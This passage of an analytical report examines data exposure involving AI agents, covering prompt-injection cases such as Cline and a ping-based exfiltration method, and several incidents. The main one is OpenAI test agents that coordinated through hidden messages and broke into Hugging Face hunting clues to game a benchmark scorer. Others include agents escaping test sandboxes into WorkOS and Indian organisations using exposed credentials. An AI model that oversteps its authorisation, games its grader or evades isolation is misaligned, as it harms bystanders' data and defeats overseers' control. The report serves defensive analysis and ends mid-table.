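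OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, responded by removing three of those providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), some only as a precaution. The company found no breach of its own systems.

The test is strong evidence that thieves read prompts and try the keys they find, because nobody could have obtained those keys without access to the prompts. It doesn't measure how many real keys they took, because Dragos put the keys in its prompts on purpose, and how often real prompts contain keys depends on what agents read. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too. A theft of this kind would also include text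 that people typed into a chatbot themselves, so agents would account for only part of the loss.

In a related case, an agent contributed to a leak at the provider Together AI. The company said its coding agent had published a credential in a public code repository, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The credential gave access to a private collection of customer prompts from June and July, which an outsider downloaded. The prompts included five decoy credentials from security researchers.

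### Whether the AI mattered

Security specialists worried about stolen tokens and malicious plug-ins long before AI agents had access to email. Each of the main cases can therefore be read either as a failure of AI or as an ordinary security failure at a company that sold AI.

| Case | Best argument that the AI mattered | Best argument that any integration would have failed alike |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw skills | The agent can follow a skill's written instructions and run a harmful command itself | Browser extensions from open marketplaces have stolen passwords too |
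| Cline | The agent could obey a sentence in the title of a bug report | The damage also required a shared cache and a token that Cline failed to cancel |
| Salesloft Drift | A chatbot that deals with customers needs standing access to their records | The thief used tokens and scripts, and Klue's customers lost similar data in the same way |
| Context.ai and Vercel | The product was built for agents that act across applications, which encourages broad grants | Vercel's settings would probably have let an employee approve any other application just as broadly |
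| Composio | The foothold was an agent connected to systems that could change connectors | An ordinary monitoring program with the same connections would have been as useful to an intruder |

The AI clearly mattered in Cline's case. A conventional program for sorting bug reports might have matched keywords in the title, but it would not have followed an instruction there to run a command. In Drift's case, no one has shown that the chatbot's behaviour affected the theft, and the comparison with Klue strongly suggests that it didn't.

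Whether the Composio breach happened partly because the monitoring tool was an AI agent depends on how the intruder got into it. If the intruder used prompt injection, a fixed script would have been safer. If the intruder exploited a bug in the software around the model, the tool being an agent explains little. Composio's description of "brute-forcing" exploits sounds more like a bug, but the company also says that a language model generated the attack patterns, which could have included text aimed at the tool's model. The published account is consistent with both explanations.

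A broader argument for AI's importance in these breaches is that AI tools can keep many credentials in one place. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to several AI providers. One installation can have keys for all of them, along with cloud permissions and connections to internal tools, so whoever breaks into it may get all of these at once. Agents also tend to need broader permissions than older software, because operators can't know in advance which applications a task will involve.

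Agents also accumulate records that intruders can steal. In November, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a program for running models, to enter the systems of the AI company NEAR AI. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder accessed 18 agents on an old system and retrieved their chat histories, settings and logs. The flaw was an ordinary software bug, but much of the exposed data existed because the agents had kept records of their work.

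Demand for agents gives people a new reason to connect all their accounts to integration services, which were already gathering access tokens in one place before agents were common. Composio had roughly 1.7 million active connections by May 2026, a sign of how far this had gone. Companies can limit the access they grant to agents, as they can for any other software.

A model that never followed a stranger's instructions would have blocked the route to Cline's publishing token, and possibly the one into Composio. It would have made no difference at Salesloft or Context.ai, because the thieves there had tokens and didn't need the model. Narrower permissions and short-lived credentials would have limited those thefts by giving the thieves less access and less time to use it.

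## Exposure without an attacker

An agent can also expose data when nobody is trying to steal it. It may give a person wrong advice, put data in the wrong place while doing its task, or go beyond its task to reach a goal. Any of these could happen at the wholesaler whose agent chases unpaid invoices.

| Failure | How it could happen at the wholesaler | Whose access exposes the data |
|---|---|---|
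| Wrong advice | A colleague can't open the invoice folder. The agent suggests sharing it by public link, and the office manager does so | The manager's |
| Data in the wrong place | The agent attaches the list of all fourteen debtors to every reminder | The agent's |
| Going beyond the task | A customer disputes an invoice. The agent finds a password for the customer's ordering system in an old email and logs in to check | The customer's, through a password nobody gave the agent for this |

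Narrower permissions help most with misplaced data. They do little about wrong advice, which an agent can give without any access to the data, and they may not stop an agent that looks for another way to get access.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent inside Meta gave wrong technical advice on an internal forum. An employee followed it, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", which The Daily Perspective's *Meta's AI agent went rogue, exposing internal data to unauthorised engineers* (2026) describes as the company's second-highest severity level.

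Accounts differ on how the agent came to give the advice. The AI Incident Database reports that it posted to the forum without approval, and The Daily Perspective reports that it took an action nobody had directed. But *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes a routine query to the agent. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also describes an engineer consulting the agent directly, on the forum. If the agent posted without approval, it overstepped before anyone acted on the advice. But "rogue" is the wrong word if it only gave a bad answer to an engineer's question, since a chatbot with no permissions could have caused the same exposure.

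Most accounts say user data was exposed, while INCIBE found no evidence that external user data had been compromised. Both may be true, since data can be readable for two hours without anyone taking it. Knowles reports that Meta confirmed the incident and said the data did not leave the company. Meta's security teams detected and ended the exposure.

In every version, the employee made the change that opened the data. The agent didn't have to read any of it, so taking away its access to databases would have made no difference. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have helped if the approver spotted the mistake. Requiring a second person to check any change that opens data to more staff would have been more reliable, and it would also protect against bad advice from a colleague or a web page.

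The earlier test was whether the data would have stayed private if the agent had never had its access. By that test, the Meta incident is a weak example of the danger of system-level permissions, because at most the agent's permission to post on the forum contributed to the exposure.

It is hard to say how serious the exposure was. Knowles describes a large volume of information, but at a company with billions of users that could be almost any amount. Exposure to a company's own staff counts toward the threshold of 100 million people, so an incident like this could in principle pass it. But this data was exposed to Meta's employees. The company can presumably check its logs to see who opened what, and it can discipline anyone who misused the data, which it couldn't do after a leak to the open internet.

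### Data in the wrong place

Together AI's coding agent mistakenly published a credential in a public code repository. Publishing code is ordinary work for such an agent, but the code shouldn't have contained the credential.

In September 2026, about 13,000 screenshots that coding agents had left in public repositories were found. An agent that has changed a web page can't easily tell from the code whether the page looks right, so it opens the page in a browser and takes a screenshot. If it saves the screenshot in the project folder and someone then publishes the folder, anyone can see what was on the screen. This does no harm if the page contained only invented test data, but if the agent was logged in to a live system, the screenshot may show real customers' data. The damage therefore depends on how many screenshots contained private data, rather than on the total number. Screenshots are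 also harder to check than code because most tools that look for leaked passwords search text.

In November, an agent that read whole configuration files leaked passwords from them. Suppose an agent needs to know which server a program connects to. The server's name is on one line of the configuration file, and the password is on the next. An agent that opens the whole file puts both into its context, and the password can then turn up in a log, an error report or a comment on code. Searching the file for the one line would keep the password out of the context. The wholesaler's agent could make a similar mistake when it requests every column of a table.

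The broadest figures on leaked credentials come from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting such leaks. According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), GitGuardian reported that developers exposed nearly 29 million secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024. Changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the rate of changes made without it.

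The entry's title claims more than these figures show. If AI assisted a share *s* of all changes, and those changes leaked at twice the normal rate, the total would be 1 + *s* times what it would have been otherwise. This would explain the whole 34% increase only if AI went from assisting no changes to assisting about a third of them within one year. AI may well also have added to the total by helping people publish more code. But a higher leak rate among AI-assisted changes doesn't establish that the AI put the secrets there. A person may have typed the key into the file before the agent touched it, and people who rely on AI may be less experienced or may be building programs that connect to more services.

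GitGuardian also analysed secrets from developers' computers hit by the second wave of Shai-Hulud, an attack that spread through software packages in late 2025. SC Media reports that GitGuardian identified 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760, or about one in nine, still worked when it checked. The share may have been higher before the owners learned of the attack. Most machines held ten secrets or fewer, but 5% held more than a hundred. Companies' internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to have secrets written into the code.

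Given these numbers, a coding agent with shell access on an ordinary developer's laptop has a fair chance of finding several credentials in the files it opens for its work, and it might accidentally expose any of them.

A single misplaced key or screenshot usually affects one project. It could cause a catastrophic breach only if the key opened a very large store of data, or if the same mistake happened in a great many places. The second possibility is more particular to agents, because a software update can introduce the same mistake into every copy of an agent, while human developers make their mistakes with passwords separately. When a popular agent saves its screenshots in the project folder by default, it does so for every customer, and the maker may not notice until screenshots from thousands of companies are already public.

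### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents going beyond their task happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the platform's live infrastructure. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

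Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research went to OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to impossible tasks. On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents, which should have been isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers had mistakenly included tasks with flaws that could not be exploited. Many of the agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer.

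The agents also found a way to leave messages for each other. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They didn't need to steal answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce ones the scorer would accept. But they had concluded from the paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they obtained the answers and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built in such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed.

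Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined the attack anyway, so clearer instructions might not have stopped them. Many were also following assignments from other agents. One agent, which joined the message board about ten hours after it opened, sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

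The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that these included cloud credentials. Hugging Face at first could not say whether the agents had reached customers' data. According to the security software company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym, in five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that other companies download.

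The agents exposed very little customer data. This may be due more to their goal than to limits on their access. A hospital's private dataset is of no use to an agent looking for a scorer, but a thief with the same credentials might have wanted it. Tampering with a popular model could have done even wider damage by putting everyone who downloaded it at risk.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, largely with the help of its own AI tools. Axios reports that when its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety rules blocked much of the work, so the staff used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

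The investigation is better evidence of the agents' behaviour than of the damage. The investigators had about 1,300 full transcripts, far too many to read in six days on site, and relied heavily on AI tools that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. They also admit that they made some judgement calls in the drafting partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. None of this gives much reason to doubt that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face detected the attack independently. The exact counts and the account of the motive are less certain.

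### The cases in India

Other organisations did not know that an agent had been in their systems. On 15 October 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a warning on its *Advisories* page and rated it critical. According to the warning, several AI model providers had voluntarily reported that their models had reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models read business records, including personal data and confidential material. In every disclosed case, they had exceeded the authorisation for their task.

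The models got in with credentials and connection settings that were already exposed, for example in public code repositories, or through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Agents in separate operations found and used the same exposed credential. This would be expected if a credential stays public, since any agent that searches the same way will find it.

None of the affected organisations detected the access. They learned of it only because the providers reviewed their own records and disclosed it. The disclosed cases are a minimum, because an incident can stay unknown if the provider doesn't review its agents' activity or chooses not to report it. It is also unclear how much data the models read, since "business records" could mean a handful of invoices or a complete customer database.

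The same notice covers a campaign by criminals who used open-source AI hacking tools against Indian organisations for money. In that case, attackers who wanted the data ran the agents. CERT-In found the campaign through its own searches. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) distinguishes this campaign from the exposure that involved no attacker, though a reader who sees only the word "critical" might not.

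According to CX Today, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI identified further cases in which its models found and used publicly exposed credentials for accounts on other services. Some of these may be the same incidents that CERT-In describes, so adding them up could count some twice.

### WorkOS

A much smaller operator can cause the same kind of exposure. In October 2026, a security researcher was testing an AI agent on hacking benchmarks when the agent left its isolated test environment and entered an internal tool at WorkOS, which makes login software. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent first entered the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October.

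Sales and support staff used the tool to look up customers. It brought together data from several systems, so one entry point gave access to all of it:

- names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles
- account histories and information about how customers used WorkOS products
- summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers
- in a limited number of support messages, the email addresses of customers' own users

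WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached its product, which other companies use to log in their users. An intruder in that service might have been able to reach those companies as well.

WorkOS's monitoring missed the agent for five days. An employee then noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, but the bulk copying had already ended. The company blames its own controls. The tool should not have been reachable from the internet, it accepted a weak credential meant for software development, and it did not limit the rate of requests.

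WorkOS at first thought it was dealing with an attacker. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported an AI-assisted hacking framework and linked to reports on the rise of agentic attacks. The researcher contacted WorkOS only after this notice appeared, and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs. Until then, the company had found nothing in its logs to show that the intrusion was an accident. Nobody has come forward as the "agentic" intruder at Bell Canada. That intrusion could in principle also have been an experiment that went wrong, although there is no positive evidence for this.

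The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody. WorkOS accepted this, and the researcher's cooperation makes it plausible, but a forensics firm can't prove that no copy exists.

### Whether these cases belong to the subject

Hugging Face, WorkOS and the Indian organisations had given these agents no permission, so from their side the intrusions were much like any other. The defences that would have helped are ordinary: removing exposed credentials from public code, blocking internet access to internal tools and watching for unusual activity. CERT-In reaches the same conclusion and calls the underlying weaknesses conventional. These cases don't show what happens when a company gives an agent access to its own mail and databases.

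There is still a good argument for including these cases. The operators hadn't asked for the data, but they had given the agents wide powers to act, and the exposure would not have happened without those powers. An agent in a hacking test can typically run any command on its machine, try thousands of approaches and keep going for hours or days without a person approving each step. On this view, the victims are bystanders, and the permissions that matter are the ones the operator gave the agent.

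But the agents' formal permissions were not always broad. OpenAI had meant its agents to be isolated, yet they sent each other messages using little more than the permission to install software packages. An auditor who looked only at the list of permissions might have found it reasonable.

The hacking tests are also an unusual setting. Their agents had instructions to break into something, so breaking into something else was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent that sends invoices. The PocketOS agent was doing routine programming when it used a stray token to delete a database, which suggests that agents given ordinary work can also misuse credentials they find. But one case is weak evidence about office agents in general, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included a highly persistent internal model that OpenAI's customers weren't using.

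These incidents are best left out of any count of breaches caused by the access that victims gave their own agents, and used instead as evidence of what agents may do when a task is blocked. An agent that treats an obstacle as a problem to solve may use every credential it finds, including those its operator never thought about.

This affects how an operator should calculate an agent's reach. The calculation for the sales manager's agent started from one mailbox. For an agent that can browse the web, the starting data also includes every public repository and any live keys other people have left there, so its reach extends to strangers' systems, as it did in India. The calculation also counts only systems that a credential will open. An agent that can find and exploit new software flaws, as Elastic reports that OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face, could expose data beyond its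 calculated reach.

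## What the incident record can show

WorkOS learned who had copied its records only because the researcher who ran the agent came forward, and the Indian organisations learned of the access from the companies behind the models. Many victims are never told, so nobody can directly count the breaches that agents cause. The available figures come from databases of news stories, surveys by security vendors and annual breach reports, which measure different things.

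### How incident databases collect cases

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link, usually to a news story. Its editors check the submission and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. The OECD's AI incidents monitor is mostly automated. Software gathers news articles from many countries, and language models pick out those that seem to describe harm from AI.

An exposure gets into either collection only if someone notices it, someone makes it public and the published account mentions AI. If N exposures happen in a year, the number recorded is roughly

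R = N × a × b × c

where a is the share that anyone notices, b is the share of those that become public, and c is the share of public accounts that mention an agent. Suppose there are 1,000 exposures, victims notice half, a fifth of those become public, and half of the public accounts mention an agent. The databases would then hold 50 cases. If journalists grew more interested in agents the next year and c rose to 90%, the count would rise to 90, although no more data had leaked than before.

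The entries also vary in scale. The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens, which may have affected more than 700 organisations, counts as one event, and so does one person's lost folder. Some entries in the OECD monitor are not incidents at all. One covers the Vertex AI exploit, which was a demonstration by researchers, and another covers GitGuardian's yearly statistics on leaked passwords, which describe a trend.

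Early news stories can also establish a version of events that later proves incomplete. In the longer version of their study for Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev cite The Guardian for the claim that PocketOS relied partly on a three-month-old backup and lost some data permanently. Railway says it restored everything. The accounts may describe the situation on different days, but a database built from the first week's coverage would record a permanent loss.

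### Cyera's 7,246 records

Halamish and Tokarev drew on both databases, as well as AI safety research, the security press and online threads where practitioners describe failures. Their records run from September 2023 to May 2026. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases as relevant to companies. Of these, the 188 cases without an attacker are those in which, by their account, an autonomous AI system directly caused harm in a company's live systems.

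Fewer than 5% of the records passed the relevance test, so the figure of 7,246 is weak evidence of how often companies' agents fail. Halamish and Tokarev also seem to have applied their rules loosely. Their examples include a coding agent that moved about $1,446 in cryptocurrency between its user's own two wallets, and a single Windows computer that lost much of its system drive. Their disruption category includes robotaxis that froze in traffic, which are not language models with access to a company's files. Several examples each rest on one user's complaint on a bug tracker.

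The study's categories, which add up to 218 and not 188, are as follows:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 |
| Weak access control, or an agent that got around its limits | 59 |
| Disruption of a service | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial loss | 19 |

Some cases may belong to two categories, though the study doesn't mention this. The proportions are similar either way. About one in ten reported cases was an exposure (10% of 218 or 12% of 188), and about half were deletions or disruptions (44% or 51%).

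Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a steep rise from December. They attribute the rise to coding agents that companies allowed to work unattended. That is plausible, but many more people were also using such agents by then, and OpenClaw's release in November had drawn attention to them. The rise doesn't show that the average agent became more dangerous, because there is no figure for how many agents were in use.

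The two versions of the study even differ on the role of attackers. The shorter one attributes the most expensive incidents to software that followed its instructions, while the longer one says that malicious attackers "caused the most harmful results". The longer version presents this as a surprise, so the sentence may be missing a "not".

Cyera sells security products for AI agents, including a service that works out which records an incident compromised, so it has a reason to present the problem as large and new. However, Halamish and Tokarev concede that their collection favours dramatic public failures and probably misses those that leave no trace. They expect exposures to be among the unreported cases, because a company that quickly replaces a leaked key may see no reason to announce the leak.

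### One breach in eight

In March, HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security for AI systems, announced that one in eight reported *AI breaches* was linked to agentic systems. The same figure appears in a widely repeated claim that one in eight of *all* breaches now involves an AI agent, which some versions credit to the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant. That claim implies many times more breaches involving agents than HiddenLayer's does.

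HiddenLayer based the announcement on a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, but its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the full report, refers to research from more than 500 security professionals. The announcement gives neither the question's wording nor the number of respondents who had experienced an AI breach. In the survey, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had had an AI breach in the past year, leaving about 172 of the 250 that did know. If half of those had had a breach, "one in eight" would describe about 11 companies out of 86. Even with a perfectly random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%.

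The meaning of "linked to" is also unclear. The agent could have been the victim's, with far too much access, or the intruder's. Respondents most often cited malware hidden in public collections of models and code as the source of AI breaches (35%), so the term "AI breach" evidently covers incidents in which no agent took part. Because the survey measured what a few hundred people believed about breaches they had heard of at work, it is weak evidence for any particular percentage, but it suggests that some companies had already traced a breach to an agent by early 2026.

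### The Verizon and IBM reports

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses case records from almost a hundred contributors, such as forensic firms, insurers and police forces. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. The report counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received the data, so an exposed database would not qualify on its own.

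Verizon's reporting period ended just before OpenClaw's release and before nearly all the major incidents involving agents. The Salesloft Drift theft falls within it, but Verizon describes Drift as a Salesforce plug-in and uses the case to illustrate breaches through suppliers. Such breaches made up 48% of the total, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon also attributes many of the year's publicised cloud breaches through suppliers to weak logins or to users and service accounts with more access than they needed.

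Verizon's report advises companies to pay special attention to service and machine accounts because intruders will probably use them in "our potential agentic AI future". This is a forecast, not a finding based on a count of breaches. Rework's *AI Agents Now Have More System Access Than Your Employees* (2026), an article for executives, presents the forecast as "a description of what attackers are already doing", although it also quotes Verizon's word "potential".

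Verizon's data on AI cover how people use it, not breaches caused by agents. One set covers 793 users whom Anthropic acted against for seeking help with hacking. Another covers employees who put company data, most often source code, into AI services their employer hadn't approved. Pasting code into a chatbot can expose data, but it doesn't give an agent access to anything.

Verizon's classification would also tend to hide an agent's mistake. It sorts those responsible for a breach into outsiders, insiders and business partners. Random chance counts as an outsider, but there is no category for software that chooses its own actions. The classification attributes all 1,750 confirmed breaches in its error category to insiders. If a developer's agent put a customer database on the open internet, a contributor would probably record it as the developer's misconfiguration.

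In a study sponsored by IBM (2026), the research firm Ponemon Institute examined 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). This is consistent with the Context.ai and Composio cases, in which much of the damage came through credentials and connections.

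Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a law firm's summary, gives the exact share as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. The category covers any compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure, so it includes an attack on a chatbot that has no tools and may well exclude an agent that leaks data without any attack. IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", but this refers mostly to attackers' use of faked voices and videos and AI-written malware.

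IBM's published findings contain no count of breaches caused by agents, but they do contain figures on machine accounts. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of the organisations secured service accounts, keys and similar credentials in their AI workflows, and that 36% of those monitored how the accounts behaved. So only about one organisation in six would be watching for an agent's account that suddenly started to copy customer records.

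Among organisations that had suffered an attack on their AI, 92% lacked proper access controls for it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that four in ten organisations overall said they limited access to their AI systems. The contrast suggests such limits help, although a company that has just had a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate, and the two figures may come from different survey questions.

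Multiplying HiddenLayer's one in eight by IBM's 21% gives a rough estimate for all breaches of about 2.6%, or some 16 of IBM's 602 organisations. The two surveys define AI breaches differently, so the true figure could easily be half or double this, but it would still be far below one in eight.

### Undercounting and overcounting

Counts miss many cases because investigators have no reason to suspect an agent that works under a person's login. Better records are possible. Google Cloud's *Exfiltration*, a technical guide, describes a detector that uses audit logs to find when an AI agent exports a database to storage outside the organisation. The detector covers one Google database service and works only if the company has turned on the right security product.

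Even a company that knows its agent was responsible may not have to say so. The GDPR requires a breach notification to describe the nature of the breach, the people affected, the likely consequences and the response. It doesn't specifically require the company to say whether an agent was involved. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted that they had withheld a breach report altogether for fear of a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure.

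Other pressures push the figures up. Vendors that sell protection for agents pay for much of the research, and large numbers get more coverage than small ones. Labels such as "AI breach" cover an intruder's fake video, an employee's pasted code and an agent with too many permissions, and readers tend to imagine whichever worries them most. Sophos also sells security, but its report on its own casework and monitoring of customers' systems is more restrained. The company found that AI was speeding up familiar kinds of attack, and that evidence of entirely new kinds was limited.

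Incident records probably undercount small exposures badly, such as a password in a log file, because few people notice them and fewer report them. Very large breaches are harder to hide, since companies in many countries must notify the people affected. The greater risk with these is mistaking the agent's role, either by blaming an agent on thin evidence or by failing to discover that one was involved.

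### Prompt injection on a mass scale

None of the main incidents is confirmed to have exposed data on a mass scale through prompt injection of a deployed agent. EchoLeak could have worked at thousands of companies, but nobody is known to have used it. At Cline, someone put an instruction to the agent in a bug report, but the company found no theft of user data. An intruder got into Composio through an agent, possibly by prompt injection or through an ordinary bug.

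Smaller thefts of this kind have probably happened. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IBM's study found that prompt injection attacks and attacks that extract private data from a model cost an average of roughly $6 million. This implies that some of the 602 organisations in the study reported a breach through prompt injection. But the participants are anonymous, and the cost of a breach doesn't reliably indicate how many people it affected.

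Demonstrations are easier to find. Researchers writing on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describe a simplified replica of a customer service agent used by McKinsey. They connected it to Salesforce and wrote an email that told it to send out customer records. Because the agent was their own, the test shows what an attacker could attempt but does not document a real attack.

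To confirm a real case, an investigator would need the injected text, a record of the agent acting on it, and proof that the data reached an outsider. The attacker's email may be gone by the time anyone investigates, and few companies keep a full record of what their agents read. With EchoLeak, the data would have left in an image request that looked like thousands of others.

The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against a single large breach than against many small ones. If one injected email had exposed the records of 100 million people, the breach would probably be public by now, even if its cause were not. But an attacker who took a few pages from each of 1,000 companies could have gone unnoticed, because each company would have lost little and none would have known about the others. A confirmed case could also exist outside the best-known incidents.

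### The main incidents compared

The largest claimed theft was from the Mexican government, and its figures are among the most disputed. The evidence of what agents did is perhaps strongest for the attack on Hugging Face.

| Incident | Role of the agent | Known size | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outsider could manipulate the victim's agent | No known theft | Strong for the flaw, which Microsoft fixed |
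| Cline | Outsider manipulated the agent; someone later used a publishing token | About 4,000 downloads, no confirmed data loss | Good: company post-mortem and outside analyses |
| OpenClaw skills | Malicious tools | Hundreds of skills, victims unknown | Good for the skills, poor for the harm |
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen tokens; the chatbot's AI apparently played no part | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Strong: Google's investigation |
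| Context.ai and Vercel | Stolen token from a product for agents | A "limited subset" of Vercel's customers | Fair: both companies' statements, which disagree about blame |
| Composio | Intruder got in through the company's agent, by an unclear route | 5,042 connections, contents unknown | Fair: detailed, but only the company's own account |
| Together AI | Company's agent published a credential by mistake | A collection of customer prompts from two months | Fair: company statement |
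| Meta | Agent gave bad advice and an employee followed it | Unknown; data open to staff for nearly two hours | Fair: Meta confirmed it, but accounts conflict |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents went beyond their test | Five datasets with test solutions, several credentials | Strong: the victim's own detection and an outside investigation |
| Indian organisations | Models went beyond their tests | Unknown | Fair: government warning based on the providers' disclosures |
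| WorkOS | Researcher's agent left its test | Bulk customer records, total unknown | Strong for the cause: an outside firm matched both sides' logs |
| Mexican government | Intruder's agent | 195 million taxpayer records claimed | Good for an intrusion, weak for the size |
| Spanish notification | Intruder's agent | Some invoices | Weak: the victim's account, which the regulator had yet to check |
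| Bell Canada | Intruder's agent, according to Bell | Business contacts and ticket titles, number of customers unknown | Good for the theft, weak for the agent's role |

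## Limiting what an agent can read and send

In most of these incidents, the damage depended on what the agent could access and where the data could go. An operator can restrict both without knowing which attack or mistake will occur.

### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. This is one of their eight design principles, and two others also matter for agents. Fail-safe defaults means that a program has no access until a rule grants it, and complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) still used the original page to teach these rules to students.

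The 1975 paper also defines confinement, which is what operators want from an agent, as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure the program can't release the data.

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program with a fixed purpose. The developer of a phone app knows what it does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that an agent has no developer who can do this. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the task changes as the agent learns more.

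An agent might answer support tickets for a retailer with two million customers. If a customer reports a missing parcel, the agent might look up the order and find that the courier left the parcel at another customer's address. The agent would then have a good reason to read the second customer's record, but nobody could have listed that record as one it would need when the ticket arrived.

The operator could open all two million records in advance, or keep them closed and accept that the agent will fail at such tickets. A model or a person could also widen the access during the task, but the attacker could try to mislead the model as well as the agent, and a person would get a great many requests. The position paper favors software that translates the user's words into formal rules and proves that the two match. Nobody can do this reliably yet, partly because words like "sensitive" have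 no formal definition.

### Credentials and the rights they carry

A narrow credential might give access to two tables in a database rather than all of them, and a short-lived one stops working after minutes or hours. The Salesloft Drift intruder used stolen tokens for at least ten days, which would have been harder if each token had lasted an hour. A short lifetime doesn't help if the intruder also gets the refresh token.

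Never giving the agent the credential is safer still. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such a design for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. A separate program, called the credential proxy, holds the credentials. The agent sends the proxy a request without a credential, and the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere, but can send requests through the proxy while in control of the agent. The proxy blocks only requests that break its limits on destination, size and rate.

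An agent can also act with the rights of whoever made the request, so that the database checks that person's rights and not the agent's. This solves the problem of the company-wide coding agent that summarised private code for developers who couldn't open it. It gives little protection when the requester has broad rights, as with EchoLeak, which would have stolen documents that the employee was entitled to read. An agent that starts on a timer has no requester whose rights it could use.

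### Outgoing connections and sandboxes

The usual way to stop a hijacked agent from sending data out is an allowlist, a list of the only destinations it may contact. In Maiti's design, a research agent can contact its model provider, GitHub and the project-management service Linear, and the network blocks and records everything else. This would stop the agent from sending query results to an unknown web address, but it might not stop the agent from publishing them on GitHub, where the attacker can also have an account.

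An allowlist also has to cover less obvious ways of sending data. Claude Code once let its agent run ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds, without approval. Ping first looks up the other computer's name. A hidden instruction could make the agent put a stolen key into that name, so that the lookup delivered the key to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies this and ten other published attacks by the design principles they violated. All eleven involved information flowing where it shouldn't, and at least six involved more access than the task needed. The researchers classified the attacks in hindsight and didn't rerun them against repaired systems.

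A sandbox keeps a hijacked agent away from the rest of the machine. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, which has to stay secure whatever its users do. They ran 16 attacks against four OpenClaw-style agents and counted how many succeeded:

| Aim of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
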